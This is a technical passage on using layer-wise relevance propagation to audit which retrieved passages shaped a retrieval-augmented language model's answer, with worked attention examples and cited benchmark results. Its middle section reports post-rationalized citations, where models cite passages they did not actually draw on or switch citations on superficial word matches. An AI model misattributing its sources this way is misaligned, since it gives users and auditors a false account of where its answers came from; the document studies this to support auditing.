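# Layer-wise relevance propagation for explaining and auditing retrieval-augmented language model outputs

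## What relevance propagation can tell an auditor about a retrieved answer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single output of a neural network. It starts from the score the network gave that output and distributes it backward, layer by layer, until every piece of the input has a share. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers, where the shares go to pixels rather than to the pieces of text in a language model's prompt.

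Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a candidate tool for auditing retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches passages related to a question and puts them in a language model's prompt before the model answers. An auditor, meaning anyone who has to judge after the fact where an answer came from, can add up the shares of relevance that LRP assigns within each passage to estimate which passages the model drew on. This is only an estimate because the shares depend on rules that researchers chose, and different rules give different shares.

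### A small retrieval-augmented system

*Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides a RAG system into retrieval, augmentation and generation. Before anyone asks a question, the system cuts its source texts into passages, converts each passage into a vector (a list of numbers representing its meaning) and stores the vectors in a database. When a question arrives, the retriever converts it into a vector and fetches the passages that match best. Augmentation usually means pasting those passages into the prompt. The language model, or generator, then writes the answer.

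Suppose a user asks in which year the Sydney Opera House opened, and the retriever returns these passages:

1. Queen Elizabeth II opened the Sydney Opera House on 20 October 1973.
2. Jørn Utzon won the design competition for the Sydney Opera House in 1957.
3. The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened to traffic in March 1932.

The model answers, "The Sydney Opera House opened in 1973." Only passage 1 contains that fact. Passage 2 is about a different event in the building's history, and passage 3 is about the opening of a bridge. Near misses like these are normal in retrieval, and each gives the model a wrong year.

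### How the model arrives at "1973"

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Many models split a year into several tokens, but the example treats 1973 as one. The model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part.

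Attention moves information between tokens. For every token the model computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. It compares the query of one token with the keys of that token and the tokens before it, which gives a list of match scores. The softmax function turns this list into positive weights that sum to one, and the token then receives the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, write this as

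$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad O = AV,$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, $d_k$ is the length of a key vector, $A$ holds the attention weights and $O$ is the output. This is the route by which "1973" in passage 1 can reach the place in the text where the model is about to write a year.

The feed-forward part processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by learned weights, applies a simple non-linear function and multiplies by weights again. Achtibat and colleagues cite earlier findings that the neurons in these layers store factual knowledge. So the model has a second way to produce "1973". If the date appeared often enough in its training data, it can come from parametric memory, even with no passage in the prompt.

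After the last layer, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one. Because each token is a separate prediction, explaining an answer requires choosing a target, the score that relevance propagation distributes over the input. In the example, the natural target is the logit of "1973" at the step where the model wrote it, since explaining the logit of "opened" would reveal little about where the date came from.

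### Influence, support and truth

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) addresses only whether a retrieved passage influenced the answer, meaning that the model's computation of the answer depended on it. It doesn't address whether the passage supports the answer, meaning that a careful reader could infer the answer from it. Nor does it address whether the answer is true, which depends on the facts, regardless of what the passages contain or how the model used them. People easily confuse influence, support and truth because all three are usually present when the system works well.

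A statement can be supported by its source and still be false if the source is wrong. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) count a statement s as supported by a source P if a generic hearer would affirm "According to P, s". The test allows some inference, so a source that gives George Harrison's birth date and the release date of his first solo album supports a statement of his age at the release. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately exclude factuality from the test and treat the quality of the source as a separate check. If passage 1 had the misprint "1937" and the model repeated it, the answer would be false but grounded, meaning that the passages support its claims. If the model had only passages 2 and 3, the answer "1973" would be true but unsupported. Many papers would call that second answer a hallucination, even though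 the date is correct.

Support and influence are harder to tell apart, because the difference may not show in the text. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, illustrate this with a question about the capital of Germany. One model takes "Berlin" from a passage and cites the passage. Another produces "Berlin" from memory, then finds a passage that agrees and cites it, so the outputs are identical. Wallat and colleagues call the second case post-rationalization, and they count a citation as faithful only if the passage both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. The opposite failure occurs when a passage influences the answer without supporting it, as when the model answers "1932" because passage 3 contains the word "opened" next to that year. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive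 Attributions in Large Language Models*, draw a similar line between corroborative and contributive attribution, although the contributing sources they consider are mostly training data.

*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) shows that a passage can influence an answer and make it false. The experiment took a value that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and repeated the question. If the model now gave the false value, it had used the passages; if it repeated the original value, it had used its memory. Across six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, memory accounted for between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims that the test could classify. One of these models, Qwen2.5-7B, could produce the original value without any passages for 220 claims, but in 191 of those cases it still gave the false value from the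 edited passages.

These rates may not hold in other set-ups, because how often a model relies on memory depends in part on how implausible the passage is. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by only 2 to 5 years, 4.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers came from memory, compared with 16.3% when they moved dates by 120 to 200 years.

An auditor can consult two sources of evidence without examining the model's internals, but neither establishes which passages influenced the answer. The first is the model's own citations. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, asked a 7-billion-parameter model who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited the passage about him. When they copied four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon summary instead, although the Ledger passage was still in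 the prompt. Citations shifted this way for 9% to 15% of claims on three question sets built from Wikipedia and for 2.9% on a set built from web pages. The test shows that a few matching words can change a citation. It does not show what produced the name, which the model may well have taken from the Ledger passage both times. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, report a compatible result after tracing the components responsible for citations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They found heavy reliance on shallow cues such as matching entities.

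The other is an entailment model, a classifier that predicts whether one text follows from another. Abbas and colleagues found that such a classifier did no better than chance, on all six models, at separating claims drawn from memory from claims drawn from the passages. They interpret this as a structural limitation, but their experiment is weaker evidence for that than it looks. The edits had removed the original value from every passage, so the claims from memory had no support, and the classifier should have detected the changed number. The limitation is still real, because with unedited passages, a recalled "1973" and a copied "1973" produce the same sentence and passage 1 supports both. Even a perfect entailment model could not tell them apart without information about the computation.

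### Sharing out a score

LRP draws that information from the network's own arithmetic. Write $f(x)$ for the output score and $R_d^{(l)}$ for the relevance of neuron $d$ in layer $l$, with layer 1 as the input. Bach and colleagues require that

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_{d} R_d^{(l+1)} = \sum_{d} R_d^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_{d} R_d^{(1)}.$$

Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation, so the shares at the input add up to the score. Positive relevance means that an input counted toward the output, and negative relevance means that it counted against it. *What is relevant in a text document?* applied the same scheme to text classifiers in 2017, with words in place of pixels.

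Conservation alone does not determine the shares. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints and note that different algorithms can satisfy them with different results. For an ordinary neuron $j$ with inputs $x_i$, weights $w_{ij}$ and a bias $b_j$ (a constant that the neuron adds), they propose a proportional rule. Input $i$ contributes $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ to the neuron's sum $z_j$, and it receives

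$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j.$$

A neuron with inputs 3 and 2, weights 2 and −1, and no bias outputs 3 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 4. Relevance propagation divides this score between the two inputs. The table compares their shares with the results of leave-one-out, which removes one input (here, by setting it to zero) and measures how much the output changes.

| Input | Contribution | Relevance | Output without it | Leave-one-out change |
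|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | (6 ÷ 4) × 4 = 6 | −2 | 4 − (−2) = 6 |
| 2 | −2 | (−2 ÷ 4) × 4 = −2 | 6 | 4 − 6 = −2 |

The shares add up to 4, and each equals the leave-one-out change. For a linear neuron, an input's relevance is therefore the amount the output would lose if that input were removed. Adding a bias of 1 would raise the output to 5 without changing either share. The bias accounts for the remaining 1, so the total matches the output if the bias is counted as an extra input.

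A propagation rule can preserve the total score and still assign relevance wrongly. Bach and colleagues give the example of a rule that divides the score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. If two inputs contribute 6 and −2 to a score of 4, this rule assigns them relevance of 3 and 1. The total is still 4, but the second input appears to have raised the score when it actually lowered it. An auditor who sees that relevance sums correctly therefore still doesn't know whether the attribution is faithful, meaning that the relevance scores match what the model used.

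The match with leave-one-out also ends once the network is non-linear. If the neuron is followed by a rectifier, which replaces negative values with zero, the output is still 4, and LRP passes relevance through unchanged, so the shares stay at 6 and −2. But without the first input the sum is −2, which the rectifier turns into 0, so the output falls by 4 rather than 6. A transformer applies non-linear functions in every layer and, in attention, multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, for which LRP needs further rules. An input's relevance in a language model is therefore not the same as the effect of removing it.

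Leave-one-out can also miss a passage's influence when another passage contains the same evidence. If the retriever had returned a fourth passage with the same opening date, removing passage 1 might hardly change the logit of "1973", even if the model had used passage 1. Abbas and colleagues explain, in discussing redundant evidence, that removal measures how much a passage adds to the likelihood of a claim, which can differ from whether the claim came from that passage.

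### What the method needs and where it stops

To run LRP, an auditor needs the model's weights and the intermediate values from the run that produced the answer. LRP uses a modified version of the backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients in training. According to Achtibat and colleagues, it takes about as much compute as a single ordinary backward pass. Each pass explains one target, so explaining a long answer takes many passes. An auditor who can reach a model only through a provider's interface cannot run LRP, because the provider keeps the weights.

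Relevance propagation does not separately show the contribution of the model's parametric memory. Conservation assigns the whole score to the tokens in the prompt, apart from what biases and similar terms absorb, and none to the learned weights. If the model recalled "1973" from training, the relevance would still go to prompt tokens, perhaps to "Sydney Opera House" in the question or to the same words in passage 2. A large share for a passage is therefore a reason to suspect that it influenced the answer, but does not prove that the fact came from there.

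The method also begins only after retrieval has ended. Hu, He and colleagues (2024), in *LRP4RAG*, write a RAG system as a product of two probabilities,

$$P(A \mid Q) = P_\phi(C \mid Q)\, P_\theta(A \mid C, Q),$$

where $Q$ is the question, $C$ the retrieved text and $A$ the answer. The first factor belongs to the retriever and the second to the generator, and they run LRP on the generator alone. The resulting scores can suggest that passage 3 pulled the answer toward 1932. They cannot explain why the retriever returned a passage about a bridge, or which better passage it left in the database. As of February 2025, Ni and colleagues knew of no work dedicated to explaining the retrieval step of a RAG system, though methods for explaining search engines and recommender systems already existed.

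## Computing token relevance in a transformer

Conservation fixes the total relevance but not how it is divided among inputs, so applying LRP to a language model requires choosing a rule for every operation between the logit and the prompt. A transformer uses only six kinds of operation: it multiplies by learned weights, adds vectors, applies element-wise functions, normalises, multiplies computed quantities by each other, and takes a softmax.

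The two variants that matter most for language models treat most of this list the same way but differ on attention, the only place where information moves from a passage to the answer. CP-LRP (conservative propagation), from *XAI for Transformers* by Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), holds the attention weights fixed and sends relevance only through the values. AttnLRP, from Achtibat and colleagues, also sends relevance through the attention weights and the softmax that produced them.

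Achtibat and colleagues derive their rules by treating each operation as if it were linear near the values it actually received:

$$f_j(x) = \sum_i J_{ji}\, x_i + \tilde b_j .$$

Here $J_{ji}$ is the slope of output $j$ with respect to input $i$, and $\tilde b_j$ is the part of $f_j(x)$ that the terms $J_{ji}x_i$ don't account for. Input $i$ receives the fraction $J_{ji}x_i / f_j(x)$ of the relevance at output $j$, and $\tilde b_j$ accounts for the rest. A rule can let $\tilde b_j$ absorb its share, spread that share over the inputs, or drop $\tilde b_j$ from the calculation. Much of the difference between LRP variants comes from this choice.

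In the formulas below, $R'$ is the relevance that arrives at an operation's output and $R$ is what its inputs receive.

### Linear layers, activations and additions

Achtibat and colleagues start the backward pass by setting the target token's relevance to its logit, leaving out the final softmax. When the model is almost certain of a token, the softmax's gradients are close to zero, so a gradient-based rule would propagate almost no relevance. To explain a probability instead, they suggest raising the softmax temperature, which flattens the distribution, but they haven't tested this.

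A sum of logits also works as a target. To explain answers of several tokens, Achtibat and colleagues add up the relevance maps of the individual answer tokens. A single pass started at all those positions gives the same total, but the total doesn't show which parts of the prompt contributed to each answer token.

The model computed the logits with a linear layer, so the first rule is the one for linear layers, called the ε-rule:

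$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon}\, R'_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j .$$

This is the proportional rule of Bach and colleagues, summed over every neuron that input $i$ feeds. The small number $\varepsilon$ takes the sign of $z_j$ and prevents division by zero. The linear approximation is exact here, and the leftover term is the bias. If the earlier neuron, with contributions of 6 and −2, has a bias of 1 and relevance of 10 arrives at its output of 5, the inputs receive 12 and −4, and the bias absorbs 2. Achtibat and colleagues count those 2 units as preserved, although no token receives them.

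In deep image models, the ε-rule gives noisy relevance maps, and the usual remedy is the γ-rule, which gives extra weight to contributions that share the sign of the neuron's output. Achtibat and colleagues saw no such noise in language models and use the ε-rule for every linear layer.

An element-wise activation function, such as the GELU or SiLU in a feed-forward layer, computes each output from a single input. The identity rule therefore assigns all of an output's relevance to that input: $R_i = R'_i$.

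Every attention and feed-forward part adds its result to the vector it received. That sum is the residual addition, and it decides how much relevance stays with a token's running vector and how much enters the layer. A sum is a linear layer whose weights all equal one, so the ε-rule covers it. For $c = a + b$ in a single dimension,

$$R_a = \frac{a}{a+b+\varepsilon}\,R'_c, \qquad R_b = \frac{b}{a+b+\varepsilon}\,R'_c .$$

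If the running vector has a value of 3 in some dimension and attention adds 1, three quarters of the relevance bypasses the attention part and one quarter goes into it. If the two terms have opposite signs, one share is more than 100% and the other is negative.

### Normalisation

Transformers rescale each token's vector before or after every part, so that its entries stay in a steady range. The awkward step is the division

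$$f_j(x) = \frac{x_j}{g(x)},$$

where $g(x)$ is the standard deviation of the entries or their root mean square. The other steps, subtracting the mean and multiplying by learned weights, are linear, and the ε-rule handles them.

The slope method fails on the division by $g(x)$. Doubling a vector also doubles $g(x)$, so the output hardly changes, and the slopes cancel along the vector's direction. Nearly all the relevance ends up in the leftover term. Ali and colleagues calculated this term's share as $\mathrm{Var}[x] / (\mathrm{Var}[x] + \varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is here the small constant inside the normalisation layer. At a variance of 1 and the common setting of $10^{-6}$, the share is well over 99%. Because a transformer normalises dozens of times before producing a logit, almost no relevance would remain.

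Ali and colleagues therefore treated $g(x)$ as a constant. Division by a constant acts on each entry separately, so the identity rule applies and no relevance is lost. Achtibat and colleagues adopted the same rule, which had been a heuristic, and derived it by taking the slopes at zero, where the problem doesn't arise, instead of at the actual input. With this rule, LRP doesn't account for how one entry of a vector can shrink the others by making the whole vector larger.

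### The attention weights and the softmax

In the attention output $O = AV$, the model computes both $A$ and $V$ from the prompt, so neither is a fixed set of learned weights. Applying the ε-rule to each factor in turn, while treating the other as the weights, would distribute the full relevance twice.

AttnLRP splits the job. The output is a sum of terms $A_{ji}V_{ip}$, where $j$ is the token receiving information, $i$ a token supplying it and $p$ a dimension of the value vector. The ε-rule shares relevance among these terms, and each term then gives half to the weight and half to the value:

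$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon}\, R'_{jp}, \qquad R(V_{ip}) = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon}\, R'_{jp}.$$

The even split follows from the Shapley value, a game-theory method that credits each factor with what it adds, averaged over the possible orders of adding the factors. With zero as the starting point, the first factor adds nothing because the other is still zero, and the second adds the whole product. Averaged over the two orders, each factor receives half the credit, regardless of their sizes. For example, a weight of 0.01 applied to a value of 100 receives half the credit.

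The weights' half then meets the softmax. Write $x_i$ for the score that the model computed for token $i$ before the softmax and $s_i$ for the resulting weight. Taking the slopes of the softmax at the actual scores gives

$$R_i = x_i\Big(R'_i - s_i \sum_j R'_j\Big).$$

A positive score receives positive relevance if its token's incoming relevance is greater than the token's weight times the total incoming relevance, and negative relevance if it is less. For a negative score, the signs are reversed.

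In this rule, a leftover term absorbs relevance, often a lot of it. Ali and colleagues had argued that a linear decomposition of a non-linear function should normally have no such term. Achtibat and colleagues accept that for normalisation and for products, which output zero when their inputs are zero. But a softmax over $N$ tokens gives each token a weight of $1/N$ even when all its scores are zero. They reason that part of its output therefore doesn't come from the scores, and that a leftover term should account for that part.

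Their other reason is numerical. If a rule enforces strict conservation by spreading the leftover relevance evenly over the scores, some of it may land on a score of exactly zero. The next rule down divides by that score plus $\varepsilon$, so the shares become extremely large. AttnLRP avoids this because it multiplies by $x_i$, which gives a zero score zero relevance. Achtibat and colleagues show the difference on a task much like a RAG query. They gave Llama 2-7B a section of the Wikipedia article on Mount Everest, asked how high the 1922 expedition climbed, and explained the token "3" that followed "8,". Under AttnLRP and CP-LRP, relevance stayed between −4 and 4. When they spread the leftover evenly, or applied the identity rule to the softmax, relevance reached about $10^{15}$ in both directions and the maps looked like random noise.

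After passing back through the softmax, relevance reaches the product of queries and keys that produced the attention scores. The same rule applies here as for the product of attention weights and values, so half of each score's relevance goes to the query's token and half to the key's token. The relevance then passes back through linear layers to the tokens' residual stream vectors.

CP-LRP skips most of these steps by holding $A$ fixed, which makes $AV$ an ordinary linear layer. The values get all the relevance except what $\varepsilon$ absorbs, and the queries and keys get none.

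| Operation | AttnLRP | CP-LRP | What absorbs relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | ε-rule | ε-rule | Biases |
| Element-wise activation | Identity | Identity | Nothing |
| Residual addition | ε-rule, weights of one | ε-rule, weights of one | Nothing beyond ε |
| Division in normalisation | Identity | Identity | Nothing |
| Weights times values | Half to each | All to the values | Nothing beyond ε |
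| Softmax in attention | $x_i(R'_i - s_i\sum_j R'_j)$ | No relevance enters | The leftover term, in AttnLRP only |
| Queries times keys | Half to each | No relevance enters | Nothing beyond ε |

### One attention readout, worked through

In a made-up example, a token attends to two earlier tokens with scores of 1.386 and 0. Since $e^{1.386}$ is about 4, the softmax gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The tokens' values are single numbers, 2 and 7, so the output is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 7 = 1.6 + 1.4 = 3. This output receives a relevance of 3.

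CP-LRP gives each token what it delivered: 1.6 to token 1 and 1.4 to token 2.

AttnLRP first splits each of these amounts equally between the value and the attention weight. The values receive 0.8 and 0.7, and the attention weights receive the same, for a total of 1.5 at the softmax. The rule for the first score gives 1.386 × (0.8 − 0.8 × 1.5) = −0.554. The second score is zero, so it receives nothing. AttnLRP then splits the −0.554 evenly between the query and the key, so the querying token and token 1 each receive −0.277. Token 1 ends with 0.8 − 0.277 = 0.523 and token 2 with 0.7.

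| | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | Output if masked | Leave-one-out change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1.6 | 0.52 | 7 | 3 − 7 = −4 |
| Token 2 | 1.4 | 0.70 | 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Querying token | 0 | −0.28 | | |
| Absorbed | 0 | 2.05 | | |

Each column of relevance sums to 3, apart from rounding. Masking a token removes it before the softmax, so the other token gets all the weight and the output becomes that token's value.

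The variants rank the tokens in opposite orders because only AttnLRP counts what the attention weights did. Combining its product rule with its softmax rule gives, for this example,

$$R(x_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, x_i\, s_i\, (V_i - O).$$

Token 1's value of 2 is below the output of 3. Its high score shifted weight away from token 2, whose value is 7, and lowered the output, so AttnLRP reduces token 1's relevance. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants and counts only the weighted values, 1.6 from token 1 and 1.4 from token 2. In a RAG system, CP-LRP can indicate which text a readout copied from, but not why the model attended to that text. It assigns the question's tokens no relevance for steering attention toward a passage.

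Leave-one-out ranks the tokens in the same order as AttnLRP here, but the two methods disagree on the sign of token 1's relevance. Masking token 1 raises the output by 4, so its leave-one-out score is strongly negative, while AttnLRP gives it a score of +0.52. The matching order is therefore weaker support for AttnLRP than it seems.

AttnLRP's ranking of the tokens can also depend on the absolute level of the scores, which has no effect on the attention readout. A softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 0 and −1.386 would produce the same weights, the same output and the same results under masking. But AttnLRP multiplies by the scores themselves. With this second pair, token 1's score gets no relevance and token 2's gets −1.386 × (0.7 − 0.2 × 1.5) = −0.554. Token 1 ends with 0.80 and token 2 with 0.42, which is the same order that CP-LRP gives. One readout can't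 establish which variant is more faithful in a full network, so that question requires tests on real models.

The absorbed amount is large whenever one token takes nearly all the weight, because the slopes of the softmax approach zero and the leftover term absorbs the half of the relevance that went to the weights. The half that went to the values still gets through, so a readout that copies from a single token returns about half its relevance, and two such readouts in a row return about a quarter. An auditor who adds up AttnLRP's relevance over the prompt should expect the total to differ from the logit, sometimes by a lot, even when the code is correct.

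### Gated layers and expert routing

Products and softmaxes also occur outside attention. In Llama 2, each feed-forward layer computes two vectors from its input, passes one through SiLU and multiplies the two entry by entry, so one gates the other. AttnLRP gives half the relevance to each factor. Both halves return to the same token, so no relevance moves between tokens at this step, but the split changes which entries of the token's vector carry relevance to the layers below.

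Mixture-of-experts models add a router. In Mixtral 8x7B, a feed-forward layer holds several separate networks, the experts. For each token the router computes a score per expert, keeps only the highest and turns those into weights with a softmax. The layer's output is

$$y = \sum_i \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_g x)\big)_i \, \mathrm{FFN}_i(x),$$

where $W_g$ holds the router's weights and $\mathrm{FFN}_i$ is expert $i$. This has the same shape as an attention readout, and AttnLRP treats it the same way, with half the relevance going to the chosen experts and half back through the softmax to the router.

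Ali and colleagues didn't discuss gates or routers, so for comparison Achtibat and colleagues extended CP-LRP to also hold the gates and routing weights fixed. They then swapped in the AttnLRP rules one layer type at a time and checked how often the most relevant token lay inside the human-marked answer. They used questions from the reading-comprehension set SQuAD v2 that Mixtral had answered correctly.

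| Rules used on Mixtral 8x7B | Most relevant token inside the marked answer |
|---|---|
| CP-LRP throughout | 50% |
| AttnLRP in attention | 70% |
| AttnLRP in attention and gates | 78% |
| AttnLRP in attention, gates and routers | 96% |

The routers matter almost as much as attention. On Flan-T5-XL, which has neither these gates nor a router, the whole switch raised the figure only from about 90% to 94%. Auditing a mixture-of-experts model with code that skips the router could produce seriously misleading relevance maps.

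The test assumes that the model took its answer only from the marked span, which Achtibat and colleagues concede isn't quite true. The low starting point comes from their own extension of CP-LRP to a type of model that Ali and colleagues never wrote rules for.

### Running the pass as a modified gradient

None of this requires a separate program for each layer. Divide the relevance of every neuron by its activation and call the result $G$, the relevance per unit of activation. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, the rule for linear layers becomes

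$$G_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, G'_j ,$$

which is the formula that ordinary backpropagation uses for gradients. Most of the machinery already exists in libraries such as PyTorch. The pass begins with $G = 1$ at the target logit, runs backward with a few changes, and ends with a multiplication by the input. The relevance of token $t$ is

$$R_t = \sum_d x_{t,d}\, G_{t,d},$$

where $x_{t,d}$ is entry $d$ of the vector with which the token entered the first layer.

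The changes to the gradient are these:

- At an element-wise activation that turns $z$ into $a$, multiply by $a/z$ instead of by the slope.
- At a normalisation layer, treat the divisor as a constant.
- At a product of two computed quantities, halve the gradient that goes to each.

Additions need no change. Neither does AttnLRP's softmax, because substituting $R'_j = s_j G'_j$ into its rule gives the ordinary softmax gradient multiplied by the scores. CP-LRP requires blocking the gradient at the attention weights and passing the full gradient to the values. With no changes to any operation, the procedure is gradient-times-input, an older attribution method that Achtibat and colleagues found much noisier.

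Achtibat and colleagues released their method as a library called LXT ("LRP eXplains Transformers"). Its documentation describes a separate version that is mathematically explicit but slow, useful for checking results on a small model. According to the documentation, LRP is patented and free only for personal and scientific use, so a firm that sells audits must get a licence first.

Computing time rarely limits LRP, which takes only a small fixed multiple of the time of one forward pass. Methods that perturb one token at a time need a forward pass per token, or 4,000 passes for a 4,000-token prompt. Memory is a bigger constraint because a backward pass needs the intermediate values of every layer. The usual way to reduce memory use is checkpointing, in which the software stores the values of only some layers and recomputes the others during the backward pass. LRP then takes two forward passes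 and one backward pass. According to LXT's documentation, memory use with checkpointing grows with the square root of the number of layers, so going from 16 layers to 64 would double it. Achtibat and colleagues give the same growth rate in a table, but describe it as logarithmic in their text.

Long prompts on large models can still require more memory than the hardware has. On a machine with four 40-gigabyte A100 GPUs, Achtibat and colleagues could run perturbation methods on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 at its full context of 4,096 tokens, but LRP with checkpointing ran out of memory. Retrieved passages easily fill a prompt of that length. Achtibat and colleagues also had to turn off FlashAttention, a faster implementation of attention, because the methods they were benchmarking need the attention weights.

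An auditor who lowers a model's numerical precision to fit it in memory can be less sure that the attributions are accurate. Achtibat and colleagues ran Mixtral with 4-bit weights and did all computation in a 16-bit format, and they list the effect of such reduced precision on the attributions as an open question.

### Relevance for a token's position

The rules so far trace relevance back only to each token's vector. A transformer also uses each token's position, and Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier LRP methods for transformers assign no relevance to it.

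Some models add a position vector $P_i$ to the token's vector $E_i$ before the first layer. The ε-rule for additions then gives the position its own share of the relevance $R(z_i)$ that arrives at the sum, entry by entry:

$$R(P_i) = P_i\, \frac{R(z_i)}{P_i + E_i + \varepsilon}.$$

If an entry is 3 in the token embedding and 1 in the position embedding, and their sum has a relevance of 8, the token receives 6 and the position receives 2. Bakish and colleagues prove that leaving out the position's share breaks conservation of relevance.

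Llama, Qwen and Gemma models use rotary positional encoding, which rotates each query and key in every layer by an angle that depends on the token's position, so that the attention score reflects the distance between two tokens. Bakish and colleagues treat the rotation as one factor of a product and assign it half the relevance of the rotated query plus half that of the rotated key. This works only if relevance reaches the queries and keys, so AttnLRP can use the rule but CP-LRP can't. Bakish and colleagues track positional relevance separately for each layer, then add all of it to the token's relevance score.

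In perturbation tests on fine-tuned classifiers and general models such as Llama 3, the combined method beat AttnLRP. Positional relevance alone sometimes did better than standard methods, which suggests that AttnLRP had been discarding a real signal.

Positional relevance can help an audit of passages, but it can also mislead, because a token can now score highly for its position in the prompt rather than its content. An auditor who wants to know whether the model used a passage's content should keep positional and content relevance separate. The final score also sums only positive contributions, so it can't show that a passage counted against the answer.

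### Rules for any computation graph

LXT and similar libraries attach their rules to named building blocks, such as linear or attention layers. A new model that arranges its blocks differently needs new code, and even the step from Llama 2 to Llama 3 took manual work, according to Lee, Smith-Halverson and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*. Their method, DynamicLRP, instead defines rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication. It applies them along the computation graph, the record of operations that a library like PyTorch keeps to calculate gradients.

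PyTorch's record of the forward pass omits some values that relevance propagation needs. The gradient of $a + b$ doesn't depend on $a$ or $b$, so PyTorch doesn't keep either value after the addition, but a rule that shares relevance between the two terms needs both. DynamicLRP postpones the calculation using a placeholder that Lee and colleagues call a promise. It follows the graph toward the input until it finds an operation whose output PyTorch stored, recomputes the missing values from there, and then carries out the postponed steps. Residual connections can create two branches that each need the other's result before they can proceed, so the algorithm breaks its normal order to look ahead. Lee and colleagues prove that the algorithm has the same time complexity as an ordinary backward pass, though it needs some extra memory for the promises.

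The rule they give for additions also differs from the ε-rule. It divides relevance by absolute size:

$$R_a = \frac{|a|}{|a|+|b|}\,R'_c, \qquad R_b = \frac{|b|}{|a|+|b|}\,R'_c .$$

The terms in the denominator can't cancel to nearly zero, so the shares stay stable. But Bach and colleagues warned about this kind of rule, because a term that lowered the sum can still receive positive relevance. Every transformer layer has two residual additions, so DynamicLRP and LXT can give different results for the same answer, including whether a passage raised or lowered the target.

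Lee and colleagues report that DynamicLRP covers 99.99% of the 31,465 operations in the graphs of 15 models, without model-specific code. The models include Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, as well as image and speech models and Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer. An earlier version of the paper counted 25 uncovered operations, 24 of which were the same tensor-splitting operation in Mamba. Coverage means only that a rule exists for an operation, not that the rule assigns relevance correctly.

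The earlier version reports encouraging but limited results. With Flan-T5-large on SQuAD v2, the most relevant token fell inside the model's answer for 98.6% of questions. On an image classifier, DynamicLRP matched AttnLRP's score in a perturbation test and ran about 1.6 times as fast, but used 1.6 gigabytes of memory to AttnLRP's 0.96. However, Lee and colleagues had set DynamicLRP to skip the softmax in attention for this test, as CP-LRP does. Achtibat and colleagues had already found that AttnLRP and a tuned CP-LRP score almost the same on image transformers, so the matching scores are only weak evidence of how well the softmax rule works in a language model.

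## Turning token relevance into passage scores

An auditor wants one score per passage, but a finished answer has many possible targets for relevance propagation. Computing the passage scores takes several choices, and each can change which passage ranks highest.

### From a finished answer to a matrix

The auditor first runs the model on the original prompt and the finished answer in a single forward pass. Each position in a language model can draw only on the tokens up to that point, so this pass reproduces the logits behind every answer token, apart from small rounding differences. This works only if the log contains the whole prompt, including the passages in their original order, the instructions, and the formatting markers that the system adds around the user's message.

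Next, the auditor picks the answer tokens to explain. In "The Sydney Opera House opened in 1973", only the year is worth tracing. If the model splits it into "19" and "73", the target should be "73", because the dates in all three passages begin with "19". The model predicts each token at the position just before it, so for an unsplit "1973" the backward pass starts from the "1973" logit at "in". A pass that starts at the position of "1973" explains what the model would write after the year.

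Each target takes one backward pass and fills one row of a matrix. The entry $R_{t,i}$ is the relevance of token $i$ for answer token $t$, and the columns cover every prompt token and every answer token before $t$. The simplest score for a passage $P$ adds up its part of the row:

$$S_t(P) = \sum_{i \in P} R_{t,i}.$$

To compute passage scores, the auditor needs to know each passage's first and last tokens and has to decide whether a title or a label such as "Passage 1" belongs to the passage.

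### Logits, log-probabilities and rivals

A token's logit is the easiest target, but it also reflects evidence that doesn't favor that token over others. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so part of the logit of "1973" may come from evidence that raised every year equally. The made-up shares below illustrate this.

| Part of the prompt | Logit of "1973" | Logit of "1932" | Difference |
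|---|---|---|---|
| Passage 1 (opened in 1973) | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Passage 2 (competition in 1957) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Passage 3 (bridge, 1932) | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| Question | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 11 | 3 |

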